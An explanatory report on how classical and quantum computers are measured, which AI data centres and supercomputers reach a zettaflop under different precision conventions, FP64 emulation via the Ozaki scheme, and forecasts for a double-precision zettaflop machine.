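# Zettaflop Computers and Large Quantum Computers: When They Arrive and What They Make Possible

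## How classical and quantum computers are measured

A zettaflop computer performs 10^21 arithmetic operations a second, about a thousand times the rate that the first exaflop supercomputer reached in 2022. It is a bigger version of the computers already in data centres, and it speeds up almost any job that can be split into many parallel calculations. A large-scale quantum computer works on different principles. It stores information in quantum states and corrects its own errors well enough to run long calculations on them, but it helps with only a fairly narrow set of problems.

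The date of each milestone depends on its definition. The largest AI data centres passed a zettaflop in 2026 if low-precision arithmetic counts. For the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation, the top-ranked supercomputer is still about 455 times too slow to reach a zettaflop.

### FLOP/s and the prefixes

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. Chips usually multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total in a single step. Chip makers generally count that step as two FLOP, and so does *Estimation*, the counting guide of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

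A gigaflop is 10^9 FLOP/s, and each subsequent prefix is a thousand times larger: tera (10^12), peta (10^15), exa (10^18) and zetta (10^21). According to IBM's *Breaking the petaflop barrier*, a person doing one calculation a second would need more than 31,000 years to match one second of a teraflop machine. The same calculation for a zettaflop machine gives about 32 trillion years, over two thousand times the age of the universe.

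The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November. Intel's ASCI Red was the first teraflop computer, reaching 1.068 teraflops in June 1997, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. Eleven years later, IBM's Roadrunner reached 1.026 petaflops, the first score above a petaflop, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*. The next thousandfold increase took nearly fourteen years. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) reports that Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached 1.102 exaflops in May 2022.

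All three records count operations on 64-bit numbers, and TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* reserves the term FLOP for those. Epoch AI counts operations at any precision. The same machine can therefore be petascale under one convention and exascale under the other. In 2018, four years before Frontier, an application on Summit, a 200-petaflop supercomputer, was already called "exascale" because it used shorter numbers. Feldman (2018), in *Supercomputing Is Heading Toward an Existential Crisis*, took this as a sign that the peta, exa and zetta labels had become ambiguous.

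### Why short numbers are cheap

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent, which sets the size, and the rest hold the digits, called the significand. *A differentiable software suite for accelerated simulation of turbulent flows* (2026) compares the precision and range of floating-point formats in a table. Double precision (FP64) has 52 significand bits, which give about 16 decimal digits, and a range up to about 10^308. A 16-bit number (FP16) has about three digits and a maximum in the tens of thousands. The usual 4-bit format can express only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. AI software makes this format usable by storing a shared scaling factor with each small block of values.

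Lower-precision multipliers need less circuitry because a chip multiplies numbers much as people do by hand, multiplying every bit of the first by every bit of the second. Multiplying two FP64 numbers, whose significands have 53 bits each (including a leading 1 that isn't stored), takes 2,809 single-bit products, while multiplying two 8-bit numbers with four-bit significands takes 16. Wang and Kanwar (2019), in *BFloat16*, gave this as one reason for the 16-bit format Google chose for its AI chips. Because a multiplier's size grows with the square of the significand's width, a multiplier for that format takes an eighth of the silicon of a 32-bit one.

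Energy per FLOP also falls as formats get narrower, though less steeply. *TransDot* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a design, not yet a manufactured chip, for an arithmetic unit that handles several formats. Its energy use, estimated from the finished layout, is 3.75 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP at 32 bits and 0.41 at 4 bits, roughly halving each time the width halves. *Occamy* (2025) describes a manufactured 432-core research processor that delivered 39.8 billion FLOP/s per watt when multiplying FP64 matrices and 263 billion with FP8 matrices, a gain of 6.6 times for an eightfold cut in bits. Some of the shortfall arose because the chip kept its arithmetic units 89% busy in FP64 but only 66% busy in FP8.

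Neural networks work well with low-precision numbers. Wang and Kanwar point out that they seldom need a value's 18th digit. Simulations are more sensitive to rounding because they feed each result into the next step, so errors can build up. Scientists usually treat FP64 as the standard because it makes robust and accurate results relatively easy to get, according to *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024).

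Chip makers have responded to the AI demand. The table below compares the peak speeds of Nvidia's H100, from the University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page, with the preliminary figures Nvidia lists for its newer Rubin chip.

| Format | Exponent + significand bits | Bit products per multiplication | Energy per FLOP, Wang and colleagues (picojoules) | H100 peak (teraflops) | Rubin peak (teraflops) |
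|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 + 52 | 2,809 | – | 34 | 33 |
| FP32 | 8 + 23 | 576 | 3.75 | 67 | 130 |
| FP16 | 5 + 10 | 121 | 1.80 | 990 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | 4 + 3 | 16 | 0.84 | 1,979 | 17,500 |
| FP4 | 2 + 1 | 4 | 0.41 | – | 35,000 |

The big jump between the 32-bit and 16-bit rows comes more from special circuits for matrix multiplication than from using fewer bits. (The H100 also reaches 67 teraflops in FP64 with those circuits.) From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed rises almost ninefold while ordinary FP64 speed does not rise. FP64 speed fell sharply in one chip between them, Nvidia's B300. Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, puts it at about 1.2 teraflops, against roughly 40 for the B200, which has the same architecture.

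Advertised speeds often include one more multiplier, sparsity. If half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern, the chip can skip them, and the maker counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. The H100's listed 8-bit speed is therefore 3,958 teraflops, twice its speed of 1,979 on ordinary, "dense" matrices. Rubin's advertised 50 petaflops at 4 bits is also a sparse figure; the dense figure is 35. Most AI work is dense, so dense figures are safer to compare.

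### Peak and sustained performance

All the chip speeds above are theoretical peaks, calculated by multiplying operations per clock tick by ticks per second and by the number of processors. TOP500 compares a machine's peak to a "speed of light", a rate that no program will exceed. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that TOP500 (2026) still ranked first in November, has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion ticks a second. Its official peak of 2.736 exaflops works out to 128 operations per core per tick.

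Real programs fall short of peak performance because cores wait for data or for each other, or are limited by the available power. The H100 has a theoretical peak of about 2,000 teraflops but hits its power limit before reaching it, according to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis. The performance that a program or benchmark achieves is called sustained performance, and its ratio to the peak is called utilisation.

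The Linpack benchmark, which determines the TOP500 ranking, times a computer as it solves a very large system of linear equations. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n^3 operations, and the score is that count divided by the running time. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires 64-bit arithmetic throughout. It forbids solving the equations in lower precision and then refining the answer, as well as using software to emulate floating-point arithmetic with integers.

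Linpack is an easy test because its problem is very regular. LineShine reaches 2.198 exaflops on it, 80% of its peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On HPCG, a benchmark with the heavy data-access patterns of many real simulations, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, which is the highest score in the world but only 0.8% of the machine's peak.

El Capitan, the American machine in second place, scores very differently depending on the test. It reaches 17.4 petaflops on HPCG, 1.809 exaflops on Linpack, and 16.7 exaflops on HPL-MxP, a variant of Linpack that does most of its arithmetic with lower-precision numbers. The highest score is about 960 times the lowest.

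AI companies seldom run Linpack, and their data centres mix chips from several makers, so analysts need a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's theoretical peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's 1,979 teraflops. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 teraflops, counts as 0.66 of an H100, and a Rubin chip would count as 8.8. A zettaflop of peak 8-bit arithmetic is about 505,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is convenient but ignores memory, FP64 speed and 4-bit speed, so two fleets with the same total can do quite different amounts of work.

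### Qubits, gates and interference

None of these units carries over to a quantum computer. An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical device, such as a single ion or a tiny superconducting circuit, that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Two numbers called amplitudes describe the combination, one for each value. An amplitude can be a complex number, and the square of its size is the probability that measuring the qubit gives the corresponding value. Measurement also destroys the combination, so a qubit that comes out as 1 is left as a 1.

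So far this looks like an elaborate coin. The difference is that amplitudes can be negative, which probabilities cannot, and so they can cancel.

A gate is an operation that changes the amplitudes, often using a pulse of laser light or microwaves. One common gate, the Hadamard, turns a 0 into the amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and a 1 into 1/√2 and −1/√2. In both cases, measuring right after the gate gives 0 or 1 with equal odds. Applying the gate twice to a 0, without measuring in between, gives 0 every time, whereas tossing a coin a second time never makes it less random. Two paths lead to a final 0, each with amplitude 1/2, and these add up to 1. Two paths also lead to a final 1, but their amplitudes are 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. Every quantum algorithm depends on this adding and cancelling, which is called interference.

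A small extension turns the example into a useful calculation. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of two inputs, and we want to know whether the two outputs agree. An ordinary computer has to apply the rule twice. A quantum computer applies it once, between two Hadamard gates, in a form that flips the sign of the amplitude of any input whose output is 1. If the outputs agree, either both signs flip or neither does, and the measurement gives 0. If they differ, exactly one sign flips, the paths to 0 cancel, and the measurement gives 1. The physicist David Deutsch posed a version of this puzzle in 1985.

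One use of the rule was enough for the measurement to show whether the two outputs agree, but both outputs remain unknown.

A set of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for every string of n bits, and a gate can act on all of them together. With 300 qubits, there are more amplitudes than atoms in the observable universe. But a measurement returns only one string, so the popular description of a quantum computer as trying every answer at once is misleading. If a program spreads the qubits evenly over all possible answers, checks every one and then measures, it gets a random answer, which is no better than guessing. To do better, the program has to make the paths to wrong answers cancel and the paths to right ones add up. People have found a way to do that for some problems, but for many others nobody has, or the gain is modest.

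### Why qubits do not convert into FLOP/s

The number of operations an ordinary computer needs to simulate a quantum computer is a poor measure of the quantum computer's speed, because it includes work whose results nobody can read. To simulate 50 qubits, an ordinary computer has to store 2^50 amplitudes, about 10^15, and update all of them for a typical gate, which takes several quadrillion FLOP. By this measure, a quantum computer that performs one gate every microsecond runs at several zettaflops, and the zettaflop computer arrived years ago. But the 50 qubits yield only 50 bits at the end, and the quantum computer needs thousands of gates to multiply two long numbers.

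Quantum computers are very slow per useful operation. Physical qubits make errors too often for long calculations, so a large machine has to spread each protected qubit over many physical ones and keep checking for errors. A protected gate therefore takes about a microsecond on fast hardware, and far longer on some other kinds. By comparison, LineShine does about two trillion FLOP in a microsecond.

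A quantum computer is therefore faster only when its algorithm needs few enough steps to make up for how slow each one is. To search N possibilities with no pattern to exploit, an ordinary computer needs about N checks, while the best quantum method, Grover's algorithm, needs roughly the square root of N. Suppose, generously to the quantum computer, that each check takes one operation on either machine, and that the ordinary computer performs 10^18 operations a second and the quantum computer 10^6. For a trillion possibilities, the ordinary computer takes a microsecond and the quantum computer takes a second. At N = 10^24, both take a million seconds, or about twelve days. The quantum computer is faster only on searches that take longer than this crossover time. For a few problems, such as factoring large numbers, the quantum algorithm needs so many fewer steps than the best known ordinary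 method that the slow gates hardly matter.

Engineers describe a quantum computer by how many protected qubits it has, how many operations it can do before an error spoils the result, and how long each operation takes.

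## What counts as a zettaflop computer

At least four definitions of a zettaflop computer are in use. Under TOP500's rules, the machine must sustain 10^21 double-precision operations a second on the Linpack benchmark. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of the machines AI companies build, uses 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses peak 8-bit speed without sparsity, on the grounds that most developers of frontier models train them that way. Oracle, a cloud company, has advertised zettaflops of 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity.

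Speed figures for a single machine can differ by a factor of about 180, depending on the numerical precision and on whether the figure is a benchmark score or a peak. Lux, a supercomputer that opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026, scored 220.79 petaflops on Linpack, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Its peak is 317 petaflops in FP64, 20 exaflops at 8 bits and 40 exaflops at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

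The table below applies the definitions to four larger machines, two of which are still only planned. The figures are in exaflops, so a zettaflop is 1,000. Many are estimates, worked out in the paragraphs that follow.

| Machine | FP64 on Linpack | FP64 peak | 16-bit dense peak | 8-bit dense peak | 4-bit sparse peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 2.736 | – | – | – |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | – | about 5 | 1,460 | 2,920 | about 11,700 |
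| Zettascale10 (planned) | – | 1 to 32 | about 2,000 | about 4,000 | 16,000 |
| FugakuNEXT (minimum targets) | – | 3 | 150 | 300 | – |

### Double precision on Linpack

No computer is close to a zettaflop by TOP500's definition. LineShine would have to be 455 times faster. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that all 500 machines on the November 2026 list add up to 19.57 exaflops, so even together they would have to be 51 times faster. Lower-precision arithmetic doesn't help LineShine much either. It has no low-precision accelerators, and its TOP500 result on the mixed-precision version of Linpack is 7.92 exaflops.

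The list leaves out most of the world's newest hardware. AI companies can submit their machines, as Microsoft did with Eagle, a cloud system built from H100s that ranks seventh with 561.2 petaflops. But the biggest AI sites have no Linpack score, so anyone comparing them with LineShine has to use chip specifications.

### Colossus 2

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known AI data centre. In late November 2026 Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. At 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, that is 2.92 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 2.9 zettaflops, at 8 bits. The site's Nvidia chips run half as fast at 16 bits, for a total of about 1.5 zettaflops. Both figures are theoretical peaks. A single job spread over the whole site would sustain a zettaflop at 34% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, or 69% with 16-bit numbers.

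A site needs about 505,000 H100-equivalents to reach a zettaflop at 8-bit precision and about 1.01 million at 16-bit. In Epoch AI's timeline of record holders, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had 490,000 on 27 February 2026, just short of the 8-bit threshold. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, passed that threshold on 23 March with about 690,000.

Colossus 2 was the first site to pass the 16-bit zettaflop mark. The timeline projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 1 July, but Epoch AI's more recent page, *Colossus 2*, dates the expansion to 15 June. The only other site past the mark is OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which reached 1.019 million H100-equivalents on 1 November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

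I would not rely on the exact days, because Epoch AI often works from satellite images of cooling equipment. Its analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size could mean that New Carlisle was still below a zettaflop in March, or that Prometheus was already above one in February. The chip counts for Colossus 2 are more reliable because they come from a SpaceX securities filing, which lists 110,000 GB200 processors, then 110,000 GB300s, then at least 220,000 more GB300s. (These are B200 and B300 chips mounted with an Nvidia CPU.) However, Nvidia also uses "GB200" for a unit holding two B200 chips. Epoch AI reads the filing as counting single chips, but if it counts pairs, every figure for the site would double.

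The chip counts also allow an estimate of peak performance in double precision (FP64). A GB200 chip has an FP64 peak of about 40 teraflops, and *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 44.8 on a chip of the same generation. *Ozaki 2.5* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives about 1.4 teraflops for the GB300. The 110,000 GB200s supply 4.4 exaflops, and the 330,000 GB300s in the filing add less than half an exaflop. The chips installed since June add about 0.2 more if they are also GB300s. The total is about 5 exaflops, which is slightly less than twice LineShine's peak and about 1/200 of a zettaflop. The GB200s, which are the oldest fifth of the chips, supply nearly nine-tenths of it.

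### Oracle's zettaflops

In September 2024, Oracle (2024) announced the "first zettascale" cloud cluster, with up to 131,072 Nvidia Blackwell chips and a peak of 2.4 zettaflops. The announcement doesn't give the number format, but the peak works out to 18.3 petaflops per chip, which Blackwell chips reach only on 4-bit numbers with sparsity. The same announcement lists a cluster of 16,384 H100s at 65 exaflops, or 4 petaflops per chip, which is the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers with sparsity. The two figures therefore aren't comparable with each other, let alone with LineShine's. In dense 8-bit arithmetic, the "zettascale" cluster would peak at about 0.6 zettaflop.

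Its successor, Zettascale10, qualifies more easily. Oracle plans to connect 800,000 chips around Abilene, and its figure of 16 zettaflops assumes 20 petaflops per chip at 4 bits, according to heise online's *Zettascale10*. On a GB200, half of those 20 petaflops come from sparsity, and going from 4 to 8 bits halves the speed again. That leaves about 4 zettaflops at 8 bits and 2 at 16 bits.

Oracle scheduled its full system of 800,000 chips for the second half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene, the system's main site, had about 400,000 chips at the start of November. For double precision, heise online estimates that the full system would reach 32 exaflops with perfect scaling, which implies 40 teraflops a chip. That speed matches the GB200, but about three-quarters of the chips that Epoch AI counted at Abilene in November were B300s, which are much slower in double precision.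 If all 800,000 chips were B300s, the total would be 1.1 exaflops, half of LineShine's score.

### FugakuNEXT and "effective" zettaflops

The Japanese research institute RIKEN is developing FugakuNEXT with Fujitsu and Nvidia and plans to start operating it around 2030. RIKEN expects it to be the first "Zetta-scale" supercomputer for scientific computing, capable of more than 600 exaflops at 8 bits with sparsity, according to insideHPC's *RIKEN Teams with Fujitsu and NVIDIA on FugakuNEXT HPC-AI Platform* (2025). Even with sparsity counted, 600 exaflops is 40% short of a zettaflop. Without sparsity, the target is 300 exaflops, equal to about 152,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 already has nearly ten times that capacity.

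RIKEN uses the word in a second sense. *The Convergence of HPC, AI, and Quantum* (Matsuoka, 2025), a talk by the director of RIKEN's supercomputing centre, sets a goal of "effective zettascale", which multiplies the gain from faster hardware by the gain from better methods. The model is an earthquake simulation on Fugaku, RIKEN's current machine. Fugaku's hardware was 42 times faster than its predecessor's, and a method that partly replaces equations with AI predictions was about 25 times faster. Together they made the simulation 1,070 times faster, which Matsuoka counts as an effective 10 exaflops, compared with Fugaku's Linpack score of 0.442 exaflops.

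For FugakuNEXT, Matsuoka expects speedups of 10 to 20 times from hardware, 2 to 8 times from lower precision or emulation, and 10 to 25 times from AI approximations. The overall target is about 100 times Fugaku's performance, with 1,000 times or more for some programs. These combined speedups are useful to a seismologist who wants to know how long a job will take, but they can't define a zettaflop computer, because a good enough algorithm would then make an old machine zettascale with no change to its hardware.

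### When many chips are one computer

A computer's peak speed is the sum of its chips' peak speeds, whether or not the chips can work together. A Linpack score is harder to inflate by adding chips, because the whole machine has to solve one system of equations and the processors must keep exchanging results. TOP500 also admits only general-purpose systems that stay in service, so a system assembled briefly to set a record would not qualify.

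Epoch AI's totals carry no such guarantee. Epoch AI defines a data centre as one or more buildings close together, usually within 10 km, with a shared owner or operator, and notes that the buildings "may or may not be networked together". Colossus 2 has three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. The filing describes its chips as arriving in separate clusters. The 110,000 GB200s provide 0.55 zettaflop at 8 bits, and the later batch of 220,000 GB300s provides 1.1. A zettaflop at 16 bits takes about 400,000 of these chips, more than any one batch contains. The crossing dates above are therefore for whole sites, and a single job may not have had a zettaflop of 16-bit capacity available in June.

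A shared network is the obvious requirement, but networks vary in speed. In the racks that Oracle described in 2024, 72 Blackwell chips exchange data at a combined 129.6 terabytes a second, or 1.8 for each chip. Oracle's clusters of 65,536 H200s, an older chip, have a network of 52 petabits a second, or about 0.1 terabytes a second for each chip. For a program that needs constant communication, a rack may work as one computer and the cluster as a thousand separate ones, but a program that communicates less may run well across the whole cluster.

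Chips in separate buildings seem to form one computer if a single job can run on all of them. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* quotes a 2025 SemiAnalysis report that called the older Colossus 1 the largest "single-coherent cluster", leaving out Google because it trains models across several data centres. Zettascale10 is to cover several campuses within a two-kilometre radius, with an Ethernet network that lets chips read one another's memory directly. If one job can use all 800,000 of its chips, they too seem to count as one computer.

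Defining a computer by its campus alone gives arbitrary answers, because trackers disagree about where a campus ends. Epoch AI counts Colossus 1, also in Memphis, as a separate site with 276,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*). The data-centre tracker Cleanview treats the two sites as one campus, with four properties in two states. Together they would have about 3.5 zettaflops at 8 bits, compared with 2.9 without Colossus 1.

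The extreme case is the world's whole stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates it at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, or 40 zettaflops at 8 bits. By November the sites Epoch AI tracks had 15.8 million, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Epoch AI thinks its data covers 46% of the total, with a range of 30% to 79%. Dividing 15.8 million by 46% gives a total of about 34 million, or 68 zettaflops, and the range in coverage gives 40 to 104 zettaflops.

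Competing companies own these chips, and no single program can run on all of them, so their combined performance measures how much computing the world can do, not how fast any one computer is. People in supercomputing distinguish "capability" systems, meant for one very large problem, from "capacity" systems, meant for many smaller ones. TOP500 described the current boom as a shift from capability to capacity.

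The most defensible test is whether one job can use all the chips at once. Colossus 2 probably passes at 8 bits, because the batch of 220,000 chips is enough by itself if it forms a single cluster. At 16 bits, it passes only if SpaceXAI can link several batches.

### Double precision from low-precision chips

Software can get double-precision answers from chips like the GB300 that have almost no FP64 hardware. It splits each long number into short ones, multiplies them on the fast low-precision units, and reassembles the result. The usual method is the Ozaki scheme, which dates from 2012 and which Mukunoki (2025) extended to 8-bit floating-point units in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*. It has become attractive because low-precision arithmetic is so much faster than FP64 on recent chips. According to *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point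 Emulation* (2025), 8-bit integer arithmetic was about 30 times faster than FP64 on Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, and is well over 100 times faster on Blackwell.

The original version, Ozaki I, resembles long multiplication. Someone whose calculator can only multiply two-digit numbers can still find 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The four products are 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652. Shifting each to its proper place and adding them gives the exact answer, 7,006,652. Ozaki I does this with whole matrices, cutting each into "slices" of short numbers and multiplying every slice of one by every slice of the other.

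*EmuGEMM* (2026) explains that a chip makes no rounding errors when it multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in a 32-bit total. The total has room for more than 100,000 of the largest possible products. However, the number of matrix multiplications grows with the square of the number of slices. Covering the 53-bit significand of an FP64 number takes eight 7-bit slices, so up to 64 matrix multiplications replace one.

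Ozaki II uses remainders instead. To find 23 × 41, it divides both numbers by 7, 11 and 13 and keeps only the remainders. For 7, these are 2 and 6. Their product is 12, which leaves 5 when divided by 7. The same procedure gives 8 for 11 and 7 for 13. By the Chinese remainder theorem, only one whole number below 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 leaves the remainders 5, 8 and 7, and that is 943, the product of 23 and 41. A longer answer needs more divisors, but each adds only one multiplication of small numbers, so the number of multiplications grows in proportion to the answer's length.

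On matrices, the version that Matsuoka describes has four steps:

1. Scale each row of the first matrix and each column of the second, and convert the entries to whole numbers.
2. Divide every entry by each of 12 divisors, ranging from 487 to 1,089, and keep the remainders.
3. Multiply the matrices of remainders on the 8-bit units. The remainders are too long for 8-bit numbers, so the software splits them again, and the 12 divisors take 37 multiplications in all.
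4. Rebuild each entry of the answer from its 12 remainders, undo the scaling and round once to FP64.

The early versions of Ozaki II needed integer units. Nvidia cut integer speed in the B300 and Rubin, so Uchino and Ozaki adapted the method to 8-bit floating-point units in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026). *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) adapts both Ozaki I and Ozaki II to 4-bit units.

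### What emulation costs

The speedup depends mostly on how bad the chip's own FP64 hardware is. The table gives speeds for matrix multiplication in teraflops.

| Chip | Native FP64 | Emulated FP64 | Speedup | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (consumer) | 0.62 | 7.4–9.8 | 12–16 | measured |
| GH200 | 60.9 | 66.9–80.2 | 1.1–1.3 | measured |
| GB200 | – | – | up to 2.3 | measured |
| RTX Pro 6000 | – | – | up to 13.2 | measured |
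| Rubin | 33 | 200 | 6 | Nvidia's preliminary figure |
| GB300 | 1.4 | at most 135 | at most 96 | calculated ceiling |

The RTX 4090 and GH200 results come from Matsuoka's 2025 talk, and the next two come from *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025). The GB300 figures come from Matsuoka's 2026 paper, and nobody has yet confirmed them by testing the complete method.

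Rubin's 8-bit peak of 17,500 teraflops, divided by 37 multiplications, would allow 473 teraflops of emulated FP64, but Nvidia lists only about 200. Matsuoka suspects that much of the gap comes from the second step, because ordinary integer circuits have to compute the remainders before the fast units can start. With a better conversion method, the model in the paper predicts about 235 teraflops for large square matrices.

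At 200 teraflops, each double-precision operation on Rubin takes as long as about 88 8-bit operations. In 2025 Matsuoka assumed a ratio of 20, at which 200 exaflops of 8-bit integer arithmetic would yield 10 exaflops of FP64. At Rubin's ratio, FugakuNEXT's 300 exaflops of 8-bit arithmetic would yield 3.4 exaflops of emulated FP64, barely more than the 3 exaflops it should have natively. FugakuNEXT will use a later chip, so the ratio could well improve.

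The multiplications are exact, but the first step can lose accuracy. All the entries in a row share one scale, so if a row mixes huge and tiny numbers, the tiny ones lose digits. Using more slices or more divisors fixes this but takes more computation. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* presents software that checks how much precision the inputs need and adjusts to it. Each entry in its results was as accurate as with ordinary FP64, and the safeguards added less than 10% to the running time. The proof of accuracy for Ozaki II covers only software that rounds to the nearest whole number in the first step. As Matsuoka acknowledges, the available 8-bit floating-point version cuts off the fraction instead, so the proof does not cover it.

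Nvidia and AMD disagree about whether emulated FP64 is good enough. Nicholas Malaya of AMD argues that emulation does well on Linpack, where small changes in the input make small changes in the answer, but can do poorly on less stable problems from materials science and combustion, as Dataconomy reports. He adds that emulation takes about twice the memory and mishandles special cases in the floating-point standard, such as negative zero and "not a number". Dan Ernst of Nvidia replies that emulated results have proved at least as accurate as those from FP64 matrix hardware, and that most scientists can accept the departures from the standard, according to ServerNews' *FP64 у вас ненастоящий*. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question. AMD is preparing a chip with strong FP64 hardware, though it is also testing emulation on its own chips.

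### Should an emulated zettaflop count?

TOP500 does not accept emulated runs. It explicitly bans only emulation that uses integer arithmetic, but its rule against lower precision seems to cover 8-bit floating-point units as well.

The case for a blanket ban on counting emulated FP64 looks weak to me on accuracy grounds alone. An FP64 circuit also builds a long product out of many short ones, and a user who gets the same digits has little reason to care whether hardware or software combined them. We should count the double-precision operations delivered, not the 88 or so 8-bit operations used to produce each one.

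The better objection is that the Ozaki scheme speeds up little besides matrix multiplication. Linpack is almost entirely matrix multiplication, while many simulations spend their time fetching data from memory. There are exceptions, such as an earthquake-wave simulation described in Matsuoka's talk, which ran 3.4 times faster on 8-bit integer units with FP64-equivalent accuracy after its developers rewrote the central calculation. But an emulated Linpack score would exaggerate a machine's general usefulness even more than an ordinary one does. Ranking emulated scores separately, as is already done for mixed precision, would deal with this.

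For now, whether emulated FP64 counts makes no difference to the date. ServerNews reports that Blackwell chips deliver up to 150 teraflops of emulated FP64. If the GB200s in Colossus 2 reached that speed and the GB300s reached their maximum of 135 teraflops, the site would deliver about 80 exaflops, or 8% of a zettaflop. Reaching an emulated zettaflop would take 5 million Rubin chips at Nvidia's listed speed. Those chips would have the 8-bit capacity of 44 million H100s, more than the world's estimated total of 34 million H100 equivalents in November 2026.

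## Forecasts of when zettaflop computers arrive

Zettaflop computers arrived in 2026 for low-precision arithmetic. The forecasts that remain open are about when a computer will reach a zettaflop in double precision, which none has come close to doing, and how much larger AI sites will get.

Nearly all of the double-precision forecasts assume that supercomputers have sped up at a steady rate, that the rate will continue, and that somebody will pay for a zettaflop machine. LineShine is 455 times too slow, a gap of 8.8 doublings, so under these assumptions the wait is 8.8 times the doubling time. But the speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about once a year in one period and once every four years in another.

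### Forecasts for double precision

Liao, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Moving from exascale to zettascale computing*, expected a zettaflop by 2035. They plotted TOP500 scores since 1993 and allowed for a slowdown that they dated to about 2013. They correctly expected the first exaflop machines between 2020 and 2022. To get from there to a zettaflop by 2035, speed must double every 1.3 to 1.5 years. Their target is slightly easier to reach than a zettaflop on Linpack, because they counted peak 64-bit speed, as Feldman noted. A zettaflop is 366 times LineShine's peak 64-bit speed.

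Intel's date was much earlier. In October 2021 Pat Gelsinger, then its chief executive, told the trade publication The Next Platform that the company had a "huge internal initiative" to reach zettascale in 2027. He described this as a thousandfold gain in five years, which would require performance to double every six months. The date was a company target that wasn't based on any trend, and Intel will almost certainly miss it in double precision.

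At a chip conference in 2023, Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, projected a later date for a zettaflop supercomputer, around 2035, based on performance doubling every 1.2 years. She also projected that the machine would draw 500 megawatts, which she called impractical. The 2035 date therefore depends on engineers finding a way to keep performance growing at that rate.

Su's figures also show how much the trend depends on budgets. The speed of graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the computing in recent supercomputers, was doubling only every 2.2 years. Over ten years that makes a chip 23 times faster, while a doubling every 1.2 years makes a supercomputer about 320 times faster. The remaining factor of 14 has to come mainly from buying more chips for each machine or switching to faster kinds of chip.

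In a 2023 talk reported by The Next Platform, Rick Stevens, who directs computing research at Argonne National Laboratory, said he thought a low-precision zettaflop machine would be possible by the end of the decade, though its usefulness was uncertain. He thought a 64-bit machine would probably not arrive before 2035, and that wide use of zettascale machines would take 15 to 20 years, which means 2038 to 2043. He based these forecasts mostly on the history of exascale computing. American planning for exascale began with workshops in 2007, and Frontier came fifteen years later, after delays and changes of technology.

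Stevens was also planning a successor to Aurora, Argonne's exascale computer. Argonne wanted the new machine to be eight times as powerful and to arrive in 2028 or 2029. Stevens expected that machines two or three generations later could approach half a zettaflop in low precision. He thought every large centre would face the open question of how to divide such a machine between AI and high-precision simulation. He also wanted modular designs, which would let a laboratory replace components every two years instead of every five.

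The low-precision forecast was too cautious, since AI companies reached a zettaflop at low precision about four years before the end of the decade. The laboratories may still be on Stevens's schedule. Eight times Aurora's Linpack score of 1.012 exaflops would be about 8 exaflops, and a zettaflop is more than 120 times that.

Stevens gave quantum computers the same 15 to 20 years to come into wide use, but was more confident about the classical machines. He estimated that two weeks of computing time on an exascale computer cost about $7 million, while solving one problem on a quantum computer with up to 10 million qubits could cost $5 billion to $20 billion. He argued that laboratories should therefore keep improving classical computers while quantum ones develop, because they already know how to use classical computers on real problems.

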